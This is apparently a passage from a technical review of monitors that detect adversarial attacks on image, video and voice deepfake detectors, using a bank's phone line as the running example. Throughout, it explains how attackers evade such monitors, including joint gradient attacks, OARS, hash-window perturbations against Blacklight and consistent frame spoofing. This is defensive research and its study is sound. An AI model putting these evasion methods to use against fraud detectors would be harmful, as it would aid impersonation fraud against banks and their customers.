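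F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A monitor that flags every input in a half-attacked test set has an F1 score of 0.67 (recall 1, precision 0.5), so some of the CIFAR-10 results are less impressive than they look. Monitors trained and tested on the Carlini–Wagner attack scored about 0.73, and the others scored between 0.82 and 0.86. Monitors trained on the various attacks averaged only about 0.50 on Carlini–Wagner images. The paper's prediction that the method will "most likely" catch future attacks therefore rests mainly on results from attacks that resemble one another.

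A further experiment checked whether the monitor was merely recognising noise, by adding random noise as strong as the attackers' changes to clean images. Scores dropped by at most about 10%, so the monitor was detecting something more specific. Another experiment tried and failed to train a monitor to recognise images that the classifier got wrong without any attack, so the activations apparently revealed manipulation but not ordinary mistakes.

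The team also attacked DeepSpeech, a speech transcription network, to make it produce the wrong text. Their monitor detected the attack recordings with an F1 score of 0.82. This test is closer to phone calls than the one on handwritten digits, but a network that transcribes words may behave quite differently from one that judges whether a voice is real.

An attacker with full knowledge of both networks still succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10, but had to change the images more. On MNIST, the changes had to be 62% larger, compared with about 10% for related defences in Carlini and Wagner's survey of ten detection methods. On CIFAR-10, their average size, measured as Euclidean distance, rose from 0.14 to 5.06. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, each number's change rose from about 0.3% to 9% of the range.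 People might well notice the larger change in an image, but on a bank's phone line nobody has the original recording for comparison, and a little extra noise is normal.

### Learning what normal activity looks like

Both of these monitors need examples of attacks, but Ma and colleagues trained theirs, NIC, on clean inputs only. They borrowed the idea of an invariant from software engineering, where a programmer writes a condition that must always hold, such as "this number is never negative", and the program raises an error if the condition fails. Nobody can write such conditions for a neural network by hand, so NIC learns them as probability distributions.

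NIC learns one kind of invariant for the values in each layer. It fits a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around examples of a single category, to the activations from clean inputs. A new input gets a low probability if its activations fall outside the boundary.

The other kind describes how activity passes from one layer to the next. Modelling two whole layers together would be impractical, since a layer in one of the tested networks had 802,816 neurons. NIC uses a shortcut:

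1. Cut the classifier off after a given layer and freeze that part.
2. Add a new output layer and train it to predict the class from there.
3. Repeat this for every layer, so that each has its own early prediction.
4. Learn which pairs of predictions from neighbouring layers are common for clean inputs.

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of birds, bats and dogs. An early layer may respond to wings, teeth and fur and predict "bat", while the next layer predicts "bird". Clean pictures can easily produce that pair, but they hardly ever produce "dog" followed by "bird", so the second pair counts as suspicious. A detector that outputs only "genuine" or "synthetic" can produce just four pairs of labels. NIC uses the full probabilities, which helps, but the check would probably still reveal less on the bank's line than with many classes.

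Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 models and 11 kinds of attack. It detected over 90% of attacked inputs in each case. The false-alarm rate was below 4% for most models and below 15% on ImageNet. The attacks included dark specks like dirt on a lens, changes in brightness and pasted rectangles. These are closer than computed noise to the crude tricks real attackers use. Feature squeezing and MagNet were again less consistent.

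An attacker who knew everything about NIC could still evade it. On MNIST, such an attacker's changes had to be 1.4 times as large and took about 1,200 times as long to compute. The extra time would matter to someone altering a call in progress, but a fraudster preparing a recording in advance could start earlier.

A distance formula can describe normal activity more compactly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, cite a 2018 method by Lee and colleagues that models how activations are distributed within each class. The monitor stores the average activations μ_c of every class c, along with a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones rise and fall together. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

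D(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of activations for input x. A large D means the activations do not fit any class. Unlike ordinary distance, D accounts for the directions in which normal inputs vary.

Suppose the bank's monitor reads only two activations. Genuine calls average (5, 5), and synthetic ones average (1, 1). Each activation has a variance of 1, and the two have a covariance of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. For a call that differs from a class average by (d₁, d₂), the formula becomes:

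D = (d₁² + d₂² − 1.6 · d₁ · d₂) / 0.36

| Call | Activations | Ordinary distance from the genuine average | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 7) | 2.83 | 4.4 |
| B | (6, 4) | 1.41 | 10 |

Call A is twice as far from the average, but both of its activations are high, which is normal for genuine calls. In call B, one activation went up and the other went down. If genuine calls follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the share of them with a D above t is e^(−t/2). About 11% of genuine calls then have a higher D than A, and 0.7% have a higher D than B. A threshold of 9.2 would give a false-alarm rate of about 1% and flag B but not A.

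Such a monitor fails if an attacker moves a clone's activations to (5, 5), because D is then zero and the monitor does not flag the call. An attacker with the weights can aim for this, since D has a gradient just as the detector's loss does. Σ is also hard to estimate from a small set of calls, because real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations.

### Reading a deepfake detector's explanation maps

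The published design closest to the bank's problem protects a detector of fake video. In *XAI-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*, Pinhasov, Lapid and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor on explanation maps. An explanation map is an image that shows how strongly each pixel influenced a network's verdict. The simplest type, the saliency map, uses the gradient of the score s:

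map_i = ∂s / ∂x_i

A bright spot in the map marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot. The gradient passes only through active neurons, so an input that activates an unusual set of neurons will generally produce an unusual map. The map therefore indirectly reflects the detector's internal activity.

The system processes a video frame by frame:

1. A face detector crops the face.
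2. The deepfake detector labels the crop "fake" or "real". If the label is "fake", the process ends there.
3. If the label is "real", the system computes an explanation map from the detector.
4. ResNet50, a widely used image network, turns the face and the map into lists of features.
5. Two small additional layers use these features to label the frame "attacked" or "unattacked".

The monitor runs only after a "real" verdict, so it can catch a deepfake that passes as genuine. It misses an attack that makes a genuine customer look fake, because a "fake" verdict ends the process before the monitor runs.

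The team protected two detectors, EfficientNetB4ST and XceptionNet. Before any attack, these correctly labelled 96.6% and 99.8% of fake frames. Projected gradient descent (PGD), allowed to change each pixel by about 6% of its range, reduced those figures to 0% and 1%. The team trained the monitor only on PGD attacks, then tested it on PGD and four other attacks. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. NES and Square Attack do not need the detector's weights. NES estimates the gradient from the detector's outputs, and Square Attack tries random square patches.

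The table shows the share of frames that the monitor labelled correctly. The ranges cover the four types of explanation map that the team tried.

| Attack | EfficientNetB4ST, saliency | EfficientNetB4ST, range | XceptionNet, saliency | XceptionNet, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (used in training) | 99.6% | 94–99.6% | 91% | 83–96% |
| One-step gradient sign | 93% | 86–93% | 86% | 51–86% |
| APGD | 94% | 94–99% | 67% | 55–91% |
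| NES | 99.6% | 95–99.8% | 90% | 86–90% |
| Square Attack | 62% | 61–63% | 82% | 52–82% |

Saliency maps gave the best average, 87.5%. APGD and NES both follow the gradient, as PGD does, which helps explain the monitor's high scores for them on EfficientNetB4ST. The monitor did little better than guessing on Square Attack, which does not follow the gradient.

The monitor probably detected far fewer than 62% of the attacked frames in the Square Attack test. If half the frames in each test were attacked and the unattacked half was always the same, its 99.6% accuracy on PGD means that it raised almost no false alarms, so it would also have labelled nearly all the unattacked frames correctly in the Square Attack test. It could then reach 62% accuracy overall by detecting only about a quarter of the attacked frames.

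The test set was also small. Pinhasov and colleagues picked 60 videos, used 50 for training and took 5,000 test images from the other 10. Frames from one video share a face, a background and lighting, so the images are not 5,000 independent trials. If each video supplied the same number of frames, one difficult video could move the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

The monitor may also have scored well partly by recognising deepfakes rather than the attack. All the attacked frames started out as deepfakes, and the paper describes the comparison as real against attacked, so the unattacked frames may have been mostly genuine faces. Testing the monitor on unattacked deepfakes that the detector had wrongly labelled "real" would have been a good check.

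Pinhasov and colleagues tested whether the maps mattered by giving the trained monitors a black image in place of every map. On PGD attacks, accuracy fell from 94–99.6% to 85–89% for the EfficientNetB4ST monitor and from 83–96% to 53–82% for the XceptionNet monitor. The researchers concluded that the maps play a pivotal role. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a network trained on two inputs will often do worse when one is blank, even if it could have learned to manage without it. A fairer control would be a monitor trained on faces alone. It might come fairly close to the full system, since the EfficientNetB4ST monitor still reached at least 85% without usable maps.

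The running cost depends on the type of map:

| Map | Average time, XceptionNet | Average time, EfficientNetB4ST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 ms | 247 ms |
| Saliency | 265 ms | 358 ms |
| Input × Gradient (multiplies each gradient by its pixel) | 269 ms | 335 ms |
| Guided Backpropagation (drops negative gradients) | 338 ms | 362 ms |
| Integrated Gradients (adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image) | 3,640 ms | 8,440 ms |

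The maps also increased memory use from 1.1 to 2.1 gigabytes. Saliency maps are practical, particularly if the bank checks only some of the frames in a call. Integrated Gradients is too slow for live video and was no more accurate.

### Can secrecy protect the monitor?

Pinhasov and colleagues also ran a joint attack. It added the detector's loss for the label "real" to the monitor's loss for the label "unattacked" and searched for noise that made the sum small. With PGD as the search method, the two-model system's success rate fell to 0% of frames for XceptionNet and 0.16% for EfficientNetB4ST. When the attack took only one gradient step, the system still got 88.5% of frames right for EfficientNetB4ST, but attackers can usually take many more steps.

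They reply that this scenario is unrealistic, because somebody who uploads a video to a social media platform does not know which models the platform runs, and the operator can keep the monitor behind an interface that returns only answers. This is true of many attackers, but it does not fit well with the rest of the study, where the PGD attacks assume complete access to the deepfake detector, including its weights and face-cropping software. An attacker who has obtained all of that from a company's servers may well have obtained the monitor too.

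If the attacker can only upload videos, the relevant results are those for NES and Square Attack, which work from the detector's outputs. The monitor for EfficientNetB4ST did worst against Square Attack.

One of the study's own experiments tests the reply more directly. This attack used the detector and its explanation maps but not the monitor. It searched for noise δ that made the detector output "real" while keeping the map close to that of the unaltered deepfake:

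loss = loss_detector(x + δ, "real") + ‖map(x + δ) − map(x)‖

The system's success rate stayed above 98% of frames for EfficientNetB4ST but fell to about 0.2% for XceptionNet, where keeping the monitor secret gave almost no protection. Secrecy may help with some detectors, but the bank could find out only by running this attack on its own system. Because the code and the video dataset are public, the attacker could also train a substitute monitor and rely on attacks that fool it to fool the real one. Pinhasov and colleagues did not test this.

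Attackers can manipulate explanation maps. In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) made image classifiers produce maps of the attacker's choice while barely changing the classifiers' answers. The attack used only those answers and the maps.

### Moving a monitor to a new detector

A monitor that reads a detector's internal activity may stop working when the detector is replaced, even if nobody attacks it. Banks have to replace their detectors as speech generators improve, and a new network has different activations. A neuron that responded to one feature in the old detector may respond to something unrelated in the new one, or may have no counterpart.

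Pinhasov and colleagues tested each monitor on attacks against the other deepfake detector. Average accuracy ranged from 66% to 83%, depending on the direction of transfer and the type of map. Some of these figures may be unreliable because, in one direction, the results for two of the attacks are almost identical to the monitor's results on its original detector, which would be a remarkable coincidence for a different network.

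Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed GraphRectify for this problem. One part of it, specific to each network, takes activations from four stages of the classifier and condenses each stage into a list of 128 numbers, called a node. The other part, which can be reused across networks, measures how similar the nodes are, passes information between similar ones and outputs the probability of an attack. GraphRectify thus learns how the stages normally relate, much as NIC learns which predictions normally follow one another.

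When the owner replaces the classifier, the reusable part stays frozen. The owner trains new layers that condense the new network's activations, as well as a small network R that corrects each node. R receives the new node v_new and the node v_old that the old classifier produces for the same input:

v_corrected = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number in the node by at most 0.1. It can bring the new nodes closer to those the frozen part was trained on, but it cannot replace them with the old ones.

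The experiments used three image datasets and three changes of network, including one to MobileNetV2, which has quite a different architecture from the network it replaced. All the test attacks were detector-aware, meaning they were designed to fool both the classifier and the monitor. They reduced the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%.

| Monitor for the new classifier | AUROC | Accuracy at a fixed threshold |
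|---|---|---|
| Old monitor reused without adaptation | 0.299 | 42.5% |
| New monitor trained from scratch | 0.840 | 66.5% |
| GraphRectify | 0.877 | 70.8% |

An AUROC of 0.299 is worse than guessing because the reused monitor generally gave attacked images lower scores than clean ones. A bank that kept its old monitor after an upgrade could therefore be worse off than with no monitor.

On average, GraphRectify had a modest advantage over training a new monitor from scratch. The advantage was largest for the move to MobileNetV2, where the AUROC was 0.850 against 0.781. With only 1% of the training data for the new classifier, GraphRectify did worse than training from scratch (0.764 against 0.789), but it did better with 5% or more. This weakens the case for it somewhat, since an owner with very little data would gain the most from reusing an old monitor. Removing either the correction step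 or the old classifier's nodes as a reference lowered the AUROC to 0.819, below that of a new monitor.

Results this good against joint attacks are unusual for monitors of this kind, but the attacks could have been stronger. Each attack gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the monitor. Metzen and colleagues found that their subnetwork failed at particular weightings, so an attacker who tried several might do better here too. GraphRectify's AUROC shows that it ranked attacked images above clean ones fairly reliably, but at the fixed threshold it was wrong about nearly three inputs in ten. A bank would have to choose a new threshold after each upgrade, using recent calls and the strongest joint attacks it could produce.

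GraphRectify needs the old detector's activations for every new input, so the old detector would also have to keep running, and each call would pass through both detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training a smaller network to imitate the old detector's nodes, but they have not yet tested whether the monitor would work as well with the imitation.

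## What can a series of inputs reveal?

An attacker's calls may look suspicious only when viewed together. A stateful monitor, which keeps a record of earlier inputs, can catch the attacker while they are still preparing the attack.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose a fraudster with only black-box access has a cloned voice that the bank's detector labels "synthetic". In the boundary attack, the fraudster starts from a genuine recording that the detector accepts and moves it towards the clone in small steps, checking each time that the label is still "genuine". In the NES attack, the fraudster sends many copies of the clone, each with slightly different noise, and infers from the detector's responses which changes make a "genuine" label more likely. Both methods need closely spaced queries, because distant ones reveal little about how the detector behaves near the clone.

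Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first monitor that exploits this habit. It treats each new query as follows:

1. Reduce the query to a short list of numbers, its fingerprint.
2. Measure the distance from this fingerprint to those of the user's recent queries.
3. Average the k smallest distances.
4. If the average is below a threshold, report an attack.
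5. Store the fingerprint for later comparisons.

Here is an invented example with k = 3 and a threshold of 1.0:

| Caller | Three smallest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker trying a fourth variant | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | Alarm |
| Customer who has already rung twice about the same problem | 0.3, 0.5, 4.9 | 1.9 | No alarm |

With k = 1, the customer would have set off the alarm too. A larger k tolerates some repetition, but the monitor then needs more queries before it can react.

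Chen and colleagues used k = 50 and a neural network that gives an image and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies similar fingerprints. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would cause an alarm. On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed an average of 14,720 queries to succeed and set off 288 alarms. NES needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but if the operator closes an account at each alarm, the attacker needs hundreds or thousands of accounts.

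In both results, the monitor raised an alarm about every 51 queries. It cannot raise one before it has stored 50 queries, so it caught these attackers almost as early as its design allows. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends mainly on how many queries the attack takes. An attack that takes only 1,000 queries, the figure NIST gives for recent methods, would use up about 20 accounts, which a determined fraudster could probably obtain.

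Chen and colleagues also tried to evade their own monitor with a method they call query blinding. The attacker rotates, crops or brightens each query, hoping to make it look new to the monitor without changing the detector's answer. The successful versions still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

### One shared record

Closing an attacker's account does little if they can open new ones cheaply. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore kept one record for all users and rejected suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. Comparing one whole ImageNet picture with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes, which is too slow, so Blacklight compares fingerprints made of hashes. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different number.

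The monitor rounds every value in the image, which removes very small changes. It then slides a window along the values, hashes the contents at each position together with a secret number, and keeps 50 of the hashes. If a new query shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored query, the monitor rejects it.

A short stretch of audio shows the principle, with values rounded to the nearest 10 and windows of three values:

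| Query | Values | After rounding | Windows shared with the first query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12, 31, 48, 22, 9, 41, 33, 18 | 10, 30, 50, 20, 10, 40, 30, 20 | – |
| Variant with slight noise | 13, 29, 47, 23, 11, 38, 36, 19 | 10, 30, 50, 20, 10, 40, 40, 20 | 4 of 6 |
| Another customer | 27, 7, 44, 52, 16, 30, 8, 21 | 30, 10, 40, 50, 20, 30, 10, 20 | 0 of 6 |

Most attacks on image classifiers set off Blacklight within two to six queries, and it flagged over 90% of the queries in every attack except the boundary attack. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Against the 2019 monitor, attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. That monitor clears its record after every alarm and needs 50 more queries before it can raise another, so it can flag at most about 2% of an attack's queries.

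### Learning from rejections

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes OARS, a method that evades Blacklight by using the information each rejection gives the attacker about the monitor. OARS first varies the noise in its queries to find how much two queries must differ to get past the monitor. It then runs an ordinary attack with larger steps and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. The best versions raised the attack success rate from almost zero to almost 100% against four stateful monitors, including Blacklight and the 2019 design. The attacker did not need the monitor's code or advance knowledge that it existed.

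Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found an even simpler way to evade Blacklight. The attacker changes one value in each window-sized block by one rounding step. In the audio example, changing only the third and sixth values by 10 alters all six windows. The two recordings remain very similar, but their hashes no longer match.

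Their own monitor works in two phases. The first also compares hashed windows, but it shifts all values by a secret amount before rounding them and rounds some up at random. The attacker therefore cannot tell exactly which changes will alter a hash. This phase also rounds more coarsely than Blacklight, so it can recognise noisier variants but produces more false matches.

The second phase removes false matches by looking at the detector's soft labels, meaning its class probabilities. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift as the attack progresses. Lee and colleagues expected the probabilities for ordinary look-alikes, such as stills from a security camera, to vary without a pattern. The monitor measures this with the Ljung–Box test:

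Q = n(n + 2) · Σ_k ρ_k² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries and ρ_k is the correlation between probabilities that are k queries apart. A large Q means the order of the probabilities is unlikely to be random.

Suppose six similar calls get "synthetic" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The correlation between neighbours is 0.5, which gives a Q of 2.4 if it is the only term. A random order would give a Q at least that high about 12% of the time, which is too often to justify an alarm. If the same steady decline continues over 15 calls, the correlation rises to 0.8 and Q to 11.7, which a random order would match or exceed less than 0.1% of the time. Lee and colleagues also wait for 15 similar queries before they run the test, and they raise an alarm if a random order would give a Q at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time.

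They compared their monitor with Blacklight on five attacks. The table gives average detection rates, then false-alarm rates. The tuned Blacklight uses the settings that gave it the best accuracy in this test.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 31% | 91% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% / 0% | 54% / 0% |
| Two-phase monitor | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |

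Camera stills caused most of Blacklight's false alarms, so the second phase helps. But a 6% false alarm rate is still high for a service that receives few attacks. Each test mixed 50 attack queries into 7,000 ordinary images, so a 6% rate means 420 false alarms.

Lee and colleagues then ran OARS versions of two attacks, HopSkipJump and the boundary attack, against Blacklight and the first phase of their monitor. On ImageNet, the attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time, but never against their monitor. On CIFAR-10, neither attack succeeded against either monitor. They argue from these results that any adaptive attacker would have to add so much noise that the attack would become useless.

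That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The designers ran the only test themselves, on 20 images per dataset with a limit of 50,000 queries. With no successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. The designers' attacks also seem to have been fairly weak, since the best versions used by Feng and colleagues succeeded nearly 100% of the time against Blacklight. The test also left out the second phase, so nobody tried to hide the drift in the probabilities, for instance by mixing in decoy queries.

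Earlier claims of this kind have not held up well. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, found vulnerabilities in three other monitors whose designers had reported that OARS never succeeded. One of them, AdvQDet, resisted the usual attacks but often failed against a new one, which places the centre of the target image inside a different borrowed border for every query. The attacker alters the centre and restores the original border at the end. Randomly cropping each input before classifying it made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. Ali and colleagues did not test the two-phase monitor.

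### What limits a query log

A query log misses attacks prepared on a substitute model, so Chen and colleagues suggest combining their monitor with adversarial training against transferred attacks. The monitor has a better chance of detecting the attack if the fraudster trains the substitute on answers from the bank's detector. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a model-stealing method that repeatedly perturbs its earlier queries, and a log could reveal that pattern. But a fraudster could buy access to the same commercial detector through another company, and the bank's log would not contain those queries. The detector's supplier is therefore better placed than any single customer to keep the log.

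Legitimate calls can also resemble one another, because callers may play the same recorded announcement or have the same hold music in the background. A record shared by all users will match these calls to one another. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes such false alarms to comparing queries in pairs, and instead examines how a whole group of similar queries is connected. The effect of a false match depends on what the system does next. AdvQDet answers a suspicious query with the stored verdict on its closest match, so a legitimate user could receive the verdict on somebody else's call.

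Operators must also balance storage against how long they keep past queries. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to hold 100 queries from each of a million users, or roughly one kilobyte per query. Lee and colleagues used under 30 megabytes in their much smaller test. Operators can save space by clearing the record regularly, and Blacklight's designers suggest once a day. Feng and colleagues report the designers' estimate that an attacker who paused at each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest successful attack. Ali and colleagues point out that the attacker can instead start again after each reset with different random choices, and needs only one attempt to succeed.

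A log of calls is also a privacy risk, which is one reason Chen and colleagues store fingerprints instead of images. One-way hashes probably reveal less about a caller than a neural network's description of the voice, but they suit phone calls less well. A phone network may compress the same recording differently on each call, which would change many of the hashes. Li and colleagues tested only images and left speech to future work.

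### Detecting a campaign

When each attack comes from a different caller with a different voice, a search for near-copies will find nothing, but the bank can still look for a change in its overall stream of scores. This idea appeared in 2019 as turbidity detection and is meant to detect a campaign of attacks rather than a single input.

Suppose the monitor's scores for ordinary calls average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and its scores for attacked calls average 0.50. The scores overlap too much to judge a single call reliably. But if a tenth of the day's 400 calls are attacks, the daily average rises to about 0.23. The average of 400 ordinary calls has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the rise is about three standard deviations.

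The bank can react sooner by keeping a running total:

S_n = max(0, S_{n−1} + x_n − 0.215)

Here x_n is the latest score, and 0.215 is halfway between the ordinary average and the average during the campaign. The total keeps falling back to zero on a quiet day but tends to climb during a campaign until it crosses an alarm level.

The method works only if a fairly large share of the calls are attacks. With 10 attacks in 10,000 calls, the average rises by 0.0003, far less than its normal variation of 0.002.

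Knowing that a campaign is under way also changes how likely a single alarm is to be correct. At the middle operating point in the invented bank example, about one alarm in 250 was correct when 10 calls in 10,000 were attacks. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were attacks, nearly one alarm in three would be correct. The bank can simulate campaigns in advance and decide how far to adjust the detector's output in each case.

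### Betting against an unchanged stream

The running total works only if the bank knows how ordinary scores are distributed. A sequential test doesn't need that knowledge if it tests whether the stream is exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calls is equally likely. If later calls are systematically stranger than earlier ones, the stream is not exchangeable.

The test first gives each call a strangeness score, such as its distance from typical calls, and turns the score into a rank:

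p_n = (number of calls stranger than call n + θ · number equally strange) / n

The count covers all n calls so far, including the new one, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the stream is exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small values means recent calls are unusually strange.

*WATCH* (2025) explains the next step as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on small values of p in a game that is fair (a martingale) as long as the stream is exchangeable. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes one simple rule, the power martingale, which multiplies the wealth by ε · p^(ε−1) after each call. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p.

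| Call | p | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 31.25 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5 | 156.25 |

In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. A bank that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however many calls it receives, a guarantee that few other monitors provide.

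The guarantee makes late attacks slower to detect. The gambler usually loses on ordinary calls, and under this rule 100 of them typically shrink the wealth to a few billionths. If an attack starts then, it takes a long run of strange calls to bring the wealth back up. Versions built to detect a change keep restarting the bet, but they limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

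Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, applied such a test to sequences of images. Their strangeness scores use a neural network's representation of each image, gradient information and an estimate of how many dimensions the data occupies locally. They report that the test efficiently detects images altered by three standard attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

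The test relies on adversarial examples disrupting exchangeability, but whether they do depends on when they arrive. If one call in 50 is an attack from the first day onwards, at random times, every ordering of the calls is equally likely and the test has nothing to detect. It can reveal the start of a campaign but not a steady background of attacks. Changes in genuine calls also break exchangeability, for example when a bank acquires thousands of customers who use a different phone network.

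What a test can detect also depends on the choice of strangeness score. The documentation for MAPIE, a software library, says that no single test can detect every violation of exchangeability and recommends combining several. But running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm, as Boström (2025) notes in *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*. With 20 tests at 1% each, the overall risk could reach 20%. A bank could bring it back to 1% by raising each test's alarm level from 100 to 2,000, but every test would then react more slowly.

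### Consistency over time

In video and robotics, successive inputs should also be physically consistent. A monitor can predict the next frame and raise an alarm if the actual frame differs too much. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor in LeWorldModel, a model that plans a robot's movements from camera images.

LeWorldModel turns each frame into a list of 192 numbers, z, and predicts the next list, ẑ, from the current one and the robot's planned action. The monitor's score, called surprise, is the squared distance between prediction and observation:

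surprise = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

In the main test, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block to a goal position. The attacker knows the weights of the network that reads the images, and alters pixels so that the network's estimate of the block's position is off by about 17 pixels. Changes of at most 4 levels out of 255 to the camera frames cut the robot's success rate from above 80% to 35%. Random noise of twice that size did no harm.

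When the attacker altered a single frame, surprise rose at least 23-fold and the monitor flagged all 498 test clips at a 5% false-alarm rate. The monitor flagged only 42% to 59% of clips when the attacker altered every frame in a consistent way, which raised surprise about three- to sixfold.

A simplified example explains the difference. Suppose the block moves 2 pixels per frame and the model predicts this perfectly.

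| Camera input | Position in frames 1 to 4 | Prediction for frames 2 to 4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 12, 14, 16 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Frame 3 shifted by 17 | 10, 12, 31, 16 | 12, 14, 33 | 0, 17, 17 |
| Every frame shifted by 17 | 27, 29, 31, 33 | 29, 31, 33 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single false frame makes the block appear to jump away and back. In a consistent sequence of false frames, the block does not appear to jump, because the model bases each prediction on the false position in the frame before. The monitor checks whether the frames agree with one another, so it does not detect this kind of sequence.

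The monitor still caught about half of these clips, probably because the forgery was imperfect. The altered frames only approximate the numbers that an actually displaced block would produce, and the error varies from frame to frame. The false scene may also break physical rules, for instance when the robot pushes the real block and the false one moves without being touched. An attacker with a larger budget could reduce the approximation error, but would find it harder to avoid breaking physical rules.

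If the attack had begun halfway through a clip, the first false frame would have produced a jump like the one in the single-frame test. Similarly, a monitor that looks for sudden changes in a bank's video calls probably has a good chance of detecting a caller who switches to a fake face mid-call, but a much poorer chance if the fake is there from the first frame.

The attacker can also avoid the monitor by altering the goal image, which shows the robot where the block should end up. Doing so with the same budget cut the success rate from 87% to 32%, and surprise could not reveal the change because LeWorldModel never predicts the goal image. Bhosikar and colleagues suggest checking whether the goal image is consistent with the first camera frame, but they have not tested this. A bank that compares each caller with a stored voice sample has a similar gap if its monitor checks only the incoming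 call.

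## Why do monitors that test well do worse in use?

A monitor's test score measures its performance only on the inputs in the test. On a bank's phone line, ordinary calls are noisier than laboratory recordings, attacks are rarer than in the test, and some attacks use methods that did not exist when the bank built its monitor. Any of these differences can ruin the monitor's performance, even if no attacker knows the monitor exists.

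### An audit of two voice detectors

*Watching the Wrong Thing* (Gavin_Lee, 2026) measured several of these effects in two public models that label speech genuine or synthetic. The audit was one person's project for an AI safety course, posted on a forum under that username in August 2026. It has not been peer reviewed, and several results for the second model come from a single random seed, so they might change if somebody repeated the experiments.

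The first model, AASIST, has about 298,000 parameters and begins with 70 fixed frequency filters. The second, SSL-AASIST, replaces those filters with a large pretrained speech network and has 318 million parameters in total. The later stages are almost the same. Both models reduce about four seconds of audio to 160 numbers, called the embedding, and compute the verdict from a weighted sum of them. Both were trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of genuine and synthetic speech.

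A white-box PGD attack changed AASIST's verdict on 91.9% of the clips it altered. Random noise with the same energy changed the verdict on only 0.09%, so the attack worked because of the direction of its changes, not their size.

For each clip, the monitors computed the Mahalanobis distance from normal activations at 12 points inside AASIST and 36 inside SSL-AASIST. A monitor that flags any change would do well if the only unattacked clips were untouched recordings, so the audit also used 13,685 clips with harmless changes. About 87% of these contained added random noise as strong as an attack, and the rest had been either MP3-compressed or resampled.

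The best AASIST monitor read the embedding:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC against untouched audio | 0.987 |
| AUROC against harmlessly processed audio | 0.851 |
| False alarms on processed audio, with the threshold set on untouched audio | 73% |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms on processed audio | about 61% |

The last figure is for MP3 compression. When the comparison used added noise instead, the monitor detected 55% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Both figures would probably be lower on a phone line, because every clip started as a studio recording and none had passed through a telephone codec, a cheap microphone or a noisy room.

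### How one monitor can have all four results

Fifteen invented calls show how the four results fit together. A higher score means more suspicion.

| Calls | Monitor's scores |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 10, 12, 15, 18, 20 |
| Harmlessly processed | 19, 24, 28, 31, 40 |
| Attacked | 26, 33, 36, 42, 45 |

Every attacked call scores above every untouched one, so the AUROC against untouched calls is 1. A developer who had only those two groups might set the threshold at 21, which catches all the attacks with no false alarms. But four of the five processed calls also score above 21, so the false-alarm rate on them is 80%.

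The monitor's scores still partly separate attacked calls from processed ones. The attacked call scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.80. Raising the threshold to 41 removes all the false alarms, but the monitor then catches only two attacks in five.

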